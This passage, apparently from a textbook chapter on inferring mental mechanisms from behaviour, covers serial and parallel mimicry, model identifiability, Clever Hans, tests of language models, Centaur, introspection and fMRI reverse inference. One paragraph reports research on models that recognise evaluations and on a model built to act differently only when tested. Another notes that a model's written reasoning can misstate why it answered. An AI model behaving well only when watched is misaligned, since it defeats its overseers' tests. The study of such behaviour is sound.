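Let each comparison in the serial search take an exponentially distributed time with a mean of 38 ms. Exponential times have an odd property, which is that the time already spent makes no difference. If a comparison has been running for 100 ms, it still needs another 38 ms on average. The parallel rival starts on every item at once. It has enough capacity to finish one item per 38 ms on average and always divides this equally among the items that are left:

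| Items left | Average time for each item at its current speed | Average wait until one of them finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 152 ms | 38 ms |
| 3 | 114 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 38 ms |
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms |

With four items left, each runs at a quarter of full speed, but there are four chances for one to finish, so the average wait is still 38 ms. Each wait is also exponential and independent of the others, exactly like a comparison in the serial search. The total time for n items therefore has the same probability density in both cases:

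f(t) = t^(n−1) e^(−t/38) / (38^n (n − 1)!)

For four items, both processes take 152 ms on average, with a standard deviation of 76 ms, and both take longer than 200 ms on 23% of trials. Yet they work quite differently, since the serial search finishes its first item before starting on the others, while the parallel process works on all four at once. The parallel process is no more roundabout than the serial search it mimics, unlike some of the mimics in Anderson's theorem about mental images.

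Townsend, who helped to prove results of this kind in the 1970s, argues that a straight line mainly shows that capacity is limited. Some psychologists still called such searches serial because they considered that explanation simpler. Townsend replies that which explanation is simpler depends on what else needs explaining. With practice, response times in some tasks stop rising with the number of items, which suggests parallel processing. It may then be simpler to assume that the process was always parallel and gained capacity than that it changed from serial to parallel. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) still describe the two kinds of model as "shockingly hard to tell apart".

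### Factorial designs on whole distributions

One remedy keeps the number of items fixed and changes the speed of each item separately. This approach, systems factorial technology, grew out of additive factors. *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes* describes the smallest design, a search through two items, each either fast or slow to compare with the target. An item that looks or sounds very different from the target is fast to reject, and a similar one is slow. This gives four conditions, and the experimenter combines their average times into a single number, the mean interaction contrast:

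M(slow, slow) − M(slow, fast) − M(fast, slow) + M(fast, fast)

Suppose a fast comparison takes 20 ms on average and a slow one 60 ms, with both times exponentially distributed. The table gives the average times in ms for three processes when the response has to wait for both items and when it can follow as soon as one is finished. The serial process is equally likely to begin with either item.

| Process | Both slow | One slow | Both fast | Contrast |
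|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, waits for both | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Independent parallel, waits for both | 90 | 65 | 30 | −10 |
| Shared capacity, waits for both | 120 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| Serial, stops after one | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Independent parallel, stops after one | 30 | 15 | 10 | +10 |
| Shared capacity, stops after one | 60 | 30 | 20 | +20 |

The contrast separates the serial process from the independent parallel one in both tasks. This would hold even if each item were processed more slowly alongside another than alone, because there are always two items.

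The mimic from the last example is harder to tell apart from the serial model. When the response waits for both items, the mimic's response times match the serial model's in every condition, because the mimic always uses its full capacity and so needs the same total time however it divides the work. It does not process the items independently, since one speeds up when the other finishes. But if the response can follow the first item to finish, the mimic's contrast is +20 and the serial model's is still 0.

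The whole distribution of times contains more information than the average. Let S(t) be the probability that the response has not yet happened at time t. The survivor interaction contrast combines the four values of S(t) in the same way as the averages, at every t:

SIC(t) = S(slow, slow) − S(slow, fast) − S(fast, slow) + S(fast, fast)

Suppose two items are processed independently and in parallel. Let F be the probability that a fast item has finished by time t, and G the same probability for a slow item. If the response waits for both items, the probability that it has happened by time t is the product of their probabilities. The contrast at time t then simplifies to −(F − G)², which is never positive, whatever the distributions are. If the response needs only one item, the contrast is (F − G)², which is never negative. A serial process that waits for both items gives a curve that goes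 below zero and then above it, with equal areas. With the numbers in the table, this curve is about −0.09 at 20 ms and +0.05 at 150 ms. In a coactive process, which pools the evidence from both items before deciding, the curve dips briefly below zero and then has a larger positive part. The average contrast is positive for both this process and a parallel one that stops after one item, so only the curve distinguishes them.

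All this depends on selective influence, the assumption that changing one item affects only the time for that item. A serial process could produce the pattern in the last row of the table if the time it spent on its first item depended on the speed of the item it hadn't reached yet. That would be strange, but response times alone can't rule it out. Experimenters can partly check the assumption from the order of the response times. *Logical-rules and the classification of integral dimensions* requires responses to be quickest for two fast items, slowest for two slow items and in between for mixed pairs. Any other order shows that something has gone wrong, but selective influence can fail even when the order is right.

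Five people in Belgrade each did thousands of trials of a two-item version of Sternberg's task with made-up words. The test word came after a delay of either 0.7 or 2 seconds. One person's curves looked serial at both delays, and another's looked parallel at both. The other three people's curves looked serial after the short delay and parallel after the long one. The average over all five would have looked serial. With only five people, this is weak evidence about the effect of the delay, but Sternberg's straight line was also an average over people and could hide similar differences. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg's 2016 review of the evidence concluded that his original account, a serial exhaustive search, remains the best explanation.

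Other experiments avoid relying on the straight line by making every item on the screen a target. If people process the items independently and in parallel, with enough capacity, they should respond faster when there are more targets, because detecting any one is enough. A standard serial process should give no such speed-up. When White and Palmer tried this with written words, people detected a colour faster in two words than in one, which rules out the standard serial model for that task. When people had to judge meaning, they were slower with two targets than with one. A serial model that allows for errors can predict this, but so can some parallel models with limited capacity. People may therefore process one property of a word in parallel and another possibly in series, so a result from one task is weak evidence about the mind in general.

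### Rival models of the same choices

When people's choices vary, psychologists can also fit models to the choices. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) describes a procedure for doing this, and much of it takes place before researchers test anyone.

Suppose people repeatedly choose between two slot machines, A and B, without knowing how often each pays. One model is a reinforcement learner, which keeps a value V for each machine and updates the value of the chosen one after every outcome:

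V ← V + α(κr − V)

Here r is 1 for a reward and 0 for none. The reward scale κ is how much a reward is worth to the person, and the learning rate α is how far the value moves towards the latest outcome. The model then chooses A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β is the choice sensitivity. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at a high β the model nearly always takes the machine with the higher value. A rival model has no values at all. It stays with a machine that has just paid, switches after a failure, and now and then picks at random.

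The next step is to simulate both models on the planned task. If machine A always paid and machine B never did, both models would soon settle on A, and the experiment couldn't distinguish them. If each machine pays some of the time, the rival model will leave a good machine after one failure, while the learning model will often stay.

Fitting means finding the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. If a model gives a person's three choices probabilities of 0.5, 0.71 and 0.82, their joint probability is about 0.29, and a computer searches for the values of α, β and κ that maximize it. The search always returns some values, so researchers check whether they are meaningful using parameter recovery, in which they simulate choices with known parameters, fit the model to those choices and compare the fitted values with the true ones.

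### When only a product is identifiable

The learner above fails this test. Start both values at 0, let the learning rate be 0.3, and give the person one reward from A:

| | Choice sensitivity β | Reward scale κ | Value of A | β × value | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Second person | 1.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.71 |

The second person gets twice as much out of a reward but is half as sensitive to differences in value. More trials won't distinguish the two people, because every value the second person learns is twice the first person's, and the halved sensitivity cancels the doubling. Only the product βκ is identifiable, as with the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden unit in network A. In a recovery test, the fitted pairs would be scattered along the curve βκ = 3, although each pair would predict the choices well. A sensitivity of −3 and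 a scale of −1 would also fit. That person dislikes rewards and reliably picks the option they value less, which is the case Armstrong and Mindermann raised about tea and coffee. Modellers usually exclude it by requiring both numbers to be positive.

More data of the same kind can identify the learning rate α, but can never separate β from κ. After one reward, a rate of 0.6 with βκ = 1.5 also gives 0.71, so a single trial can't separate the rate from the product βκ. After a second reward from A, the probability of choosing A rises to 0.82 with the rate of 0.3 and only to 0.78 with the rate of 0.6.

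If a drug raises the product of κ and β from 3 to 4.5, patients may enjoy rewards more or choose more consistently, and researchers can't tell which from the fitted model. Many modellers fix κ at 1, so any difference in enjoyment between groups appears as a difference in β.

Doubling the payout would not separate the two, because it raises P(A) to 0.86 for both people. A comparison with something whose value doesn't depend on κ would. Suppose the screen offers a choice between machine A, after its one reward, and a certain payment of 0.3, and suppose people take this stated amount at face value. The first person values A at 0.3 and chooses it half the time. The second values A at 0.6 and chooses it 61% of the time. If the experimenter raises the payment until the person is indifferent, the payment equals the value of A, so the experimenter can find κ without knowing β. But if the reward scale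 applies to stated payments too, both people will be indifferent at 0.3. The experiment therefore identifies κ only if we assume that the scale doesn't apply to stated payments.

### Choosing between fitted models

Even when a model's parameters are recoverable, a rival model may fit the same choices. Model recovery tests for this. Researchers simulate data from each model, fit all the models to every simulated data set and count how often model comparison selects the one that produced the data. Suppose it selects the learning model for 90 of 100 data sets produced by that model, and for 30 of 100 produced by the stay-or-switch rule. If both models were equally plausible beforehand and the comparison selects the learning model for real data, the probability that the data came from the learning model rather than the rule is 90/(90 + 30), or 75%.

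The result depends on the parameters used in the simulations. With a learning rate of 1, the value of a machine is its last outcome, so the learner behaves much like the rule and the two are easy to confuse. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend simulating with parameter values in the range found in real people.

A model with more parameters can match the data better just by fitting noise. Under one common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, an extra parameter is justified only if it makes the data at least √n times as probable, where n is the number of choices. For 200 choices, the threshold is about 14 times. Another check is to fit the models to some of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. In a learning task, holding out whole sessions or people is safer than holding out single choices, because neighbouring choices depend on each other.

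The winner may still be a poor model, because a comparison only ranks the candidates it includes. Researchers should also simulate the winning model with its fitted parameters and check whether it behaves as the people did, for instance in how long it takes to leave a machine that has stopped paying. Prediction on held-out choices is also the main evidence for Centaur, a language model fitted to human choices. But this kind of test can't distinguish the two people in the example above, because a model with β = 3 and κ = 1 gives every held-out choice between the machines exactly the same probability as one with β = 1.5 and κ = 2.

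## Controls, transfer tests and self-reports

When two models predict the same choices in one task, an experimenter has to find another task where their predictions differ. In the best-known case, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, showed his horse Hans to the public in Berlin in 1904. Hans seemed able to add, spell and work out the weekday of a date, tapping out his answers with his right forefoot. He also answered correctly for some questioners other than von Osten, which made simple trickery unlikely.

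### Clever Hans

Either Hans worked out the answers himself or he got them from the person asking. The two explanations disagree about what happens when the questioner doesn't know the answer. Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, describes how he and his colleagues arranged this. They held up numerals so that only the horse could see them. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody but Hans could know the total. They compared the results with tests in which the questioner did know:

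| Task | Correct when the questioner knew | Correct when the questioner didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a numeral | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

The few successes in the last column look like luck, partly because Hans tended to tap three whatever the question.

These scores don't show how the answer reached the horse. Von Osten believed that Hans had such sharp hearing that a questioner only had to think the question. When he tested this by blocking the sound, for instance with ear-muffs, Hans was wrong in 19 of 20 tests, but he was right in all 28 tests where sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated the tests, however, Hans gave some correct answers with his ears covered, and did just as well when the questioner hadn't thought the question. Von Osten had probably influenced the horse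 without knowing it, by expecting it to fail.

Tests with blinders showed that the signal was visual. With large blinders, Hans was right in only 2 of the 35 tests in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In earlier tests with smaller blinders, he kept trying to peer round them, so it was often unclear whether he could see the questioner. He was right in 24% of the 25 tests in which he clearly couldn't, and in 72% of the 39 doubtful ones. Von Osten counted the doubtful tests as tests without vision, which gave about 34 correct answers out of 64 and wrongly suggested that Hans hardly needed to see the questioner.

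Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to see the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked up very slightly, and Hans stopped. The questioners did this without meaning to. Observers used stopwatches to check whether the questioner's head or the horse moved first. For two of the questioners, the head nearly always moved first, but von Osten's movements were so small that the first timings of him were inconclusive.

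The best evidence came when Pfungst made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 taps but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and waited until 14, Hans tapped 14. The signal also explained some of the horse's mistakes that looked like slips in counting. Hans's answer was one too high when the jerk came a moment late and one too low when it came too early.

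Pfungst's tests support the conclusion that Hans didn't count when he answered. Pfungst went further and concluded that Hans couldn't count at all, but failing without the signal doesn't prove that, because a horse that has always had a signal to watch for has no reason to try anything else.

### Morgan's canon

Ten years earlier, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan had proposed a rule for such cases in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under this rule, now called Morgan's canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. Morgan's dog Tony could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him first lift the latch by accident and then take many more tries to learn to do it smoothly. A visitor who hadn't seen Tony learn might have thought that he understood latches.

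The rule requires ranking faculties from low to high, and it isn't clear how to do that. Hans reacted to movements that nearly everyone around him missed, and it is hard to say whether noticing them takes a lower faculty than counting to three. The primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the canon can also favour the wrong explanation for closely related species. If a chimpanzee and a human comfort a friend in the same way, one mechanism inherited from a common ancestor requires fewer evolutionary changes than two separate ones. In *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008), the philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued that researchers should instead accept the explanation that the evidence supports, and suspend judgement if it supports none.

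Morgan later allowed explanations that appeal to a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has it. The canon seems most useful as advice about which rival explanation to test first. The argument that Hans couldn't do arithmetic doesn't depend on the canon, because his answers went wrong whenever the signal was missing.

### What a mechanism should get wrong

Some tests can't distinguish between the rival explanations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. Wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other in this maze, so an observer can't tell from the mouse's path whether it wants cheese.

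Transfer tests change the situation so that memorised answers no longer help. Brannon and Terrace (1998) trained two rhesus monkeys to touch pictures of one to four items in ascending order. The items varied in size, shape and colour. The monkeys were then tested on pairs of pictures with five to nine items, without rewards for correct answers. A monkey that had only memorised the training pictures would have to guess, but both monkeys did better than chance. They must have learned something about number that applies beyond four, though the test doesn't show how they represent it.

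Signature tests look for the particular errors and limits that a mechanism should produce. Two mechanisms could let an animal choose the larger of two amounts of food. One is a rough sense of quantity, whose accuracy depends on the ratio between the amounts, so that 4 against 8 is as easy as 1 against 2. The other keeps track of each object separately and can handle only about four at a time. In an experiment by Marc Hauser, Susan Carey and Lilan Hauser (2000), untrained rhesus monkeys watched people drop apple slices into two boxes and then approached one of them:

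| Slices | Ratio | A rough sense of quantity predicts | Tracking up to four objects predicts | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.50 | easy | easy | chose more |
| 3 or 4 | 0.75 | hard | easy | chose more |
| 4 or 8 | 0.50 | easy | failure | failed |
| 3 or 8 | 0.38 | very easy | failure | failed |

Choosing 2 slices over 1 fits both mechanisms, but an animal that can tell 3 from 4 and can't tell 3 from 8 is probably not judging by ratio. The failure with 3 and 8 also counts against the idea that the monkeys chose the box that took longer to fill, since that would have made the choice easy. However, the monkeys also chose 5 slices over 3, which a strict limit of four doesn't predict.

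The trained monkeys handled numbers up to nine, so the species doesn't rely on object tracking in every task. A behavioural signature identifies the mechanism an animal uses in one situation, and the animal may well have other mechanisms.

### Testing language models

The same problem comes up when researchers compare language models with people. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, point out that a model can fit human answers well on average and still fail in the few conditions the experiment was designed around. Translating a test into text can also remove what it measured. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test, asks people to find the pattern in a grid of shapes. To give it to language models, researchers replaced each shape with digits for its type, size and colour. This keeps the puzzle's logic but gives the model a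 list of the features that matter, which a person has to work out from the picture.

Altered versions of familiar problems work as transfer tests. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early example from researchers at Apple, changed the names and numbers in school maths problems. It also added irrelevant remarks, which lowered some models' accuracy by up to 65 percentage points. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) changed hard competition problems just enough that the original method no longer worked. The accuracy of o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell by about 16 points, and some models applied the old method anyway. That error is a sign that a model has learned the method without learning when it applies. Newer models are much better at mathematics, so these scores are out of date, but the same kind of test still works on them with new problems.

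Researchers can also use a model's training data to predict its errors. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 was one example. McCoy and colleagues (2024) reasoned that a model trained to predict text should be better at producing likely sentences than unlikely ones, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant. They gave GPT-4 messages in a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the original sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. A program that shifted each letter back would do equally well on both. OpenAI's o1 later made far fewer mistakes, but it still did better on likely sentences.

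If a model has already seen the test items in training, it may be recalling the answers. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) checked for this much as the tests on Hans did, by withholding information needed to work out the answer. SWE-bench is a set of real programming faults for models to repair. The researchers gave models only the description of a fault, without the code or a list of files, and asked which file contained it. The best model named the right file 76% of the time, but accuracy was at most 53% for faults from projects outside the benchmark. Given the 53%, some files can probably be guessed from the description, so the evidence of memory is the gap between the two figures.

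Behavioural tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test transcripts and ordinary conversations. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that can tell them apart could behave well only in tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal this. Hua and colleagues (2025) built a model that added a certain kind of note to its code only when it seemed to be under evaluation. By changing its activations, they got it to behave as it would in ordinary use even when the prompt contained signs of a test. They could check the result because they had built in the difference themselves.

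### Centaur

Centaur is the largest attempt so far to predict human choices with a single model. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). Their dataset, Psych-101, contains text versions of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. They trained Llama to predict the participants' responses, leaving its original weights unchanged and adding new ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

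Binz and colleagues mainly tested Centaur on the 10% of participants whose data they had held back. They scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choice a person actually made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.56 to 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where they were compared.

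The researchers also ran transfer tests, using tasks that were not in the training data. Centaur had been trained on a task in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure, and it predicted choices better than its rivals in a new version with magic carpets. It also beat them on a slot-machine task with three options, although no training task had exactly three. It outperformed Llama on a test of logical reasoning, which the researchers had kept out of the training data.

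Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and leave turning the model into a theory to future research. They do report that its activations predict human brain activity better than Llama's. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) write in *Not Even Wrong* that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in an earlier draft, and softened that claim in the published version.

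In one case, Binz and colleagues used Centaur to find a rule that people can understand. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5, which showed that much more of the behaviour was predictable. The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers supplied the new mechanism themselves, a rule that blended the two strategies, and it scored 71.7.

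Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information, as in the tests on Hans. They deleted the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best, and it still predicted choices better than the specialised models on all four. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, it still beat those models on two. When they instead replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J, Centaur mostly did not follow the order and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.

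Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues and doesn't understand the instructions. The result with only the choices left in the prompt is strong evidence that it uses habits such as repeating the last choice, because the model had no information about rewards. The result with the instruction to answer J is weaker evidence. The text that followed the instruction showed a participant pressing other keys, and a model trained to predict people can reasonably be expected to follow what the participant did. Centaur also did better with the original instructions than in any of the altered conditions, so the instructions do affect its predictions. Centaur's creators had not replied to Live Science's questions about these findings when it published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*

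A second criticism concerns how Centaur behaves when it makes the choices itself. Suppose someone picks slot machine 1 for 55 rounds and machine 2 for the next 45, because the better machine changed after round 50. A model that always predicts that the last choice will be repeated gets 98 of the 99 predictions after the first round right, but if it plays by itself, it never switches. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play a game of this kind. Centaur had predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it adapted less well than Llama to the change, and in some runs it never adapted.

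The two groups also disagree about a task in which people choose between slot machines. People given six free choices explore more at first than people given one, since they have time to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play and found that it earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't reproduce the difference in exploration between one choice and six. The task was designed to measure that difference, and average earnings are a poor signature here because quite different strategies can earn the same amount.

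Other critics object that Centaur lacks human limits. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Their comment, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, adds that nobody had put the model through severe tests. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped to predict how long people took to make it. The two findings are compatible, because a model's uncertainty can match how hard people find a choice without the model taking longer over harder choices.

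Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of the mind should rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur could learn to predict this pattern if it appeared in the training data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur's creators seem to treat matching outputs as enough, without defending that assumption.

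Later work makes it even harder to infer a mechanism from a model's fit to behaviour. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen smaller models trained on the same data. This training mattered about ten times more than model size for predicting choices in Psych-101, so networks of quite different sizes can fit the same people similarly well. Adding more participants of the same kind would also help little, which is a reason to collect data on tasks where the models make different predictions.

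### Asking people why

A psychologist can also ask people how they reached an answer. But their explanation is also behaviour, and the process that produces it may differ from the process it describes.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Although all four pairs were identical, 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

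Nisbett and Wilson thought people often explain their behaviour by guessing what would plausibly cause it. To test this, they compared participants' explanations with those of outsiders who had only read about the experiment. If participants could observe the real causes in their own minds, they should do better than the outsiders. In several studies the two groups gave much the same explanations, and both were wrong about the causes. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people are more reliable when they report what they are attending to at the time, for example by thinking aloud while they do a sum. The shoppers were instead asked to report a cause they may never have noticed.

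In a choice-blindness experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005), 120 people saw pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time on only 13% of these trials. On most of the others they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. These explanations can't have been reports of what caused the choice. The researchers found few differences between them and explanations of real choices, so listeners would have trouble telling the two apart, though this doesn't prove that explanations of real choices are also invented.

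### Asking models why

Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found a similar mismatch in a language model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum at roughly 92, while a parallel path works out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

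The model's explanation resembles those that outsiders gave in Nisbett and Wilson's work. Its training text included many descriptions of how people add, and it produced a typical one. It learned how to add separately from those descriptions, by being trained to produce correct sums.

Errors could help to test the two accounts without examining a system's internals. The sum 32 + 57 = 89 involves no carrying, so someone using the school method can't get it wrong by forgetting to carry. If a system with two paths estimated the sum as 83, it would answer 79, the closest number ending in 9. Errors of exactly ten on sums without a carry would therefore favour the two-path account. Researchers have few errors to study when a model rarely makes mistakes, which is one reason to look at its internals.

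Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Shah and colleagues review evidence that this text can also misrepresent what determined the answer. A model may leave out the real reason or justify an answer it was already going to give. Researchers can sometimes detect the answer in the model's activations before the reasoning begins.

To find out whether a model can ever report on its own internal state, a researcher needs to know what that state is. Lindsey arranged this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) with a method called concept injection:

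1. Record the activations that go with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtract the activations for other concepts.
2. Add the resulting pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation.
3. Ask whether the model notices an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was at the best strength and place in the network. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one, so it wasn't simply agreeing with the question. Injection also makes a model more likely to write about the concept, and the model could then infer the injection from its own words. Lindsey therefore counted an answer only if the model reported the thought before naming the concept.

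Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles a test of choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant it. Normally the model called it an accident. If he also injected the word's concept into the activations from before that answer, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, which made it better at detecting the change than most of the people with the swapped photographs, but also meant that altering that state could fool it.

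Later studies suggest that the ability is real but narrow. Hahami and colleagues (2025) got the same 20% from a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but performance fell sharply when they changed the question slightly, for instance by offering a list of concepts to choose from. The model was better at judging how strong the injection was, and was right up to 70% of the time when guessing would give 25%. A model's denial is as hard to interpret as its agreement. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) studied a model from the Qwen family that almost always denied any injection, although its inner layers contained clear signs of having detected one. After they gave it accurate information about how such introspection could work, detection rose from 0.3% to nearly 40%, with hardly any more false alarms.

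In their own version of the test, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A model that could read the content of its own activations should not make that mistake so often.

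## Recording, stimulating and damaging brains

Besides studying behaviour and self-reports, neuroscientists can record brain activity, study the effects of brain damage, and silence or stimulate parts of the brain to see what changes. None of these methods shows a mechanism directly. Researchers have to infer it, and the inference can go wrong in a different way for each method.

### Tuning curves and decoders

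A tuning curve gives a neuron's average firing rate for each value of something the experimenter varies. Suppose a neuron in the visual cortex fires 5 times a second when an animal sees a horizontal bar, 12 times for a slanted bar and 40 times for a vertical one. The neuron is tuned to vertical bars, but detecting them may not be its function. If the vertical bars were also the brightest, it may be responding to brightness. Even with perfect controls, the tuning curve doesn't show whether the neuron computes the orientation itself or receives that information from other neurons, or whether its firing affects behaviour.

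Researchers can also combine the activity of many neurons in a decoder, a model trained to predict a variable from that activity (called a probe in work on artificial networks). They might record 100 neurons while an animal watches dots drift left or right, fit a weight for each neuron on half the trials, and predict the direction on the other half. If the predictions are 90% correct, the activity carries information about direction, but the rest of the brain may not use it.

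Network B from earlier, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is on, has this gap. Its hidden unit h1 comes on when only x1 is on, and h2 when only x2 is on. A decoder that computes h1 − h2 gets 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, so it always identifies the active input. But the network's output is h1 + h2, which is 1 in both cases. Swapping the values of the two units therefore flips the decoder's result without changing the network's output.

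Silencing h1 would not reveal the mistake. The network would fail whenever only x1 is on, and a researcher could take this as proof that it needs information about which input is active, when it actually needs h1 for something else. Revealing the mistake requires changing only the decoded variable, which is easy in B and very hard in a brain.

A powerful decoder can do the computation itself. With a nonlinear step, for example, it can compute exclusive or directly from the raw inputs x1 and x2. This is one reason to prefer linear decoders, which only compute a weighted sum. They fail on the raw inputs but succeed on the hidden units of A and B, so they at least show where the answer becomes easy to read.

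Katz and colleagues (2016) found the same gap in macaques that judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Neural activity closely followed the developing decision in the lateral intraparietal area but was only weakly related to the choice in the middle temporal area. Silencing the middle temporal area with a drug made the monkeys' judgements much worse, while silencing the lateral intraparietal area the same way had no measurable effect. A researcher with only the recordings would probably have picked the wrong area as the one the judgements depended on. The lateral intraparietal area might still contribute to these decisions in an intact brain, if another area can take over at once when it is silenced.

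### From an active region to a mental process

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, so researchers can see which regions become more active during a task. Many then infer a person's mental state from the active regions. For example, if a region was active in earlier studies of reward, they conclude that a person is experiencing reward when that region is active. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference and complained of an "epidemic" of it. In one of his examples, researchers scanned rats and concluded that suckling pups was more rewarding than cocaine, because it produced more activity in the striatum, a region linked to reward.

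The conclusion would follow only if nothing except reward activated the striatum. Otherwise the activity is evidence whose strength can be calculated. Poldrack did this for the claim that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means that a person is processing language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons for activity in a cube 20 mm wide in that area:

| | Language studies | Other studies |
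|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or 19%, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or 8.5%. If language and no language seem equally likely before the scan, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of language after it:

P(language | active) = (0.19 × 0.5) / (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The ratio of the two percentages, about 2.3, is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the odds. By a common convention, anything below 3 is weak. If the task makes language unlikely, say 20%, activity raises the probability only to 36%. A lack of activity is even weaker evidence. It lowers a probability of 50% only to 47%, because most language studies didn't report activity in the cube either.

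Smaller regions are more selective. The Bayes factor rises to 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and falls to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a cube 28 mm wide. The Bayes factor also depends on how the database sorts studies. The "language" category covers many different processes, so we can't use a Bayes factor for language to tell whether someone was working out grammar or retrieving the meaning of a word.

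Other evidence can raise the starting probability. Poldrack describes a study of moral dilemmas in which researchers inferred emotion from the active brain regions. People in the study also took longer to approve than to condemn acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save others, which suggests an emotional conflict. If evidence like this brings the probability of a process to 80%, a Bayes factor of 2.3 from the scan raises it to 90%.

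Henson (2006) describes another use of imaging, which he calls forward inference. Suppose one theory holds that recognising a face and remembering where you met the person rely on the same process at different strengths, and another holds that they rely on different processes. Qualitatively different patterns of brain activity in the two tasks would favour the second theory. Researchers don't need to know what each region does, but they must assume that one process wouldn't produce both patterns.

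### What brain damage separates

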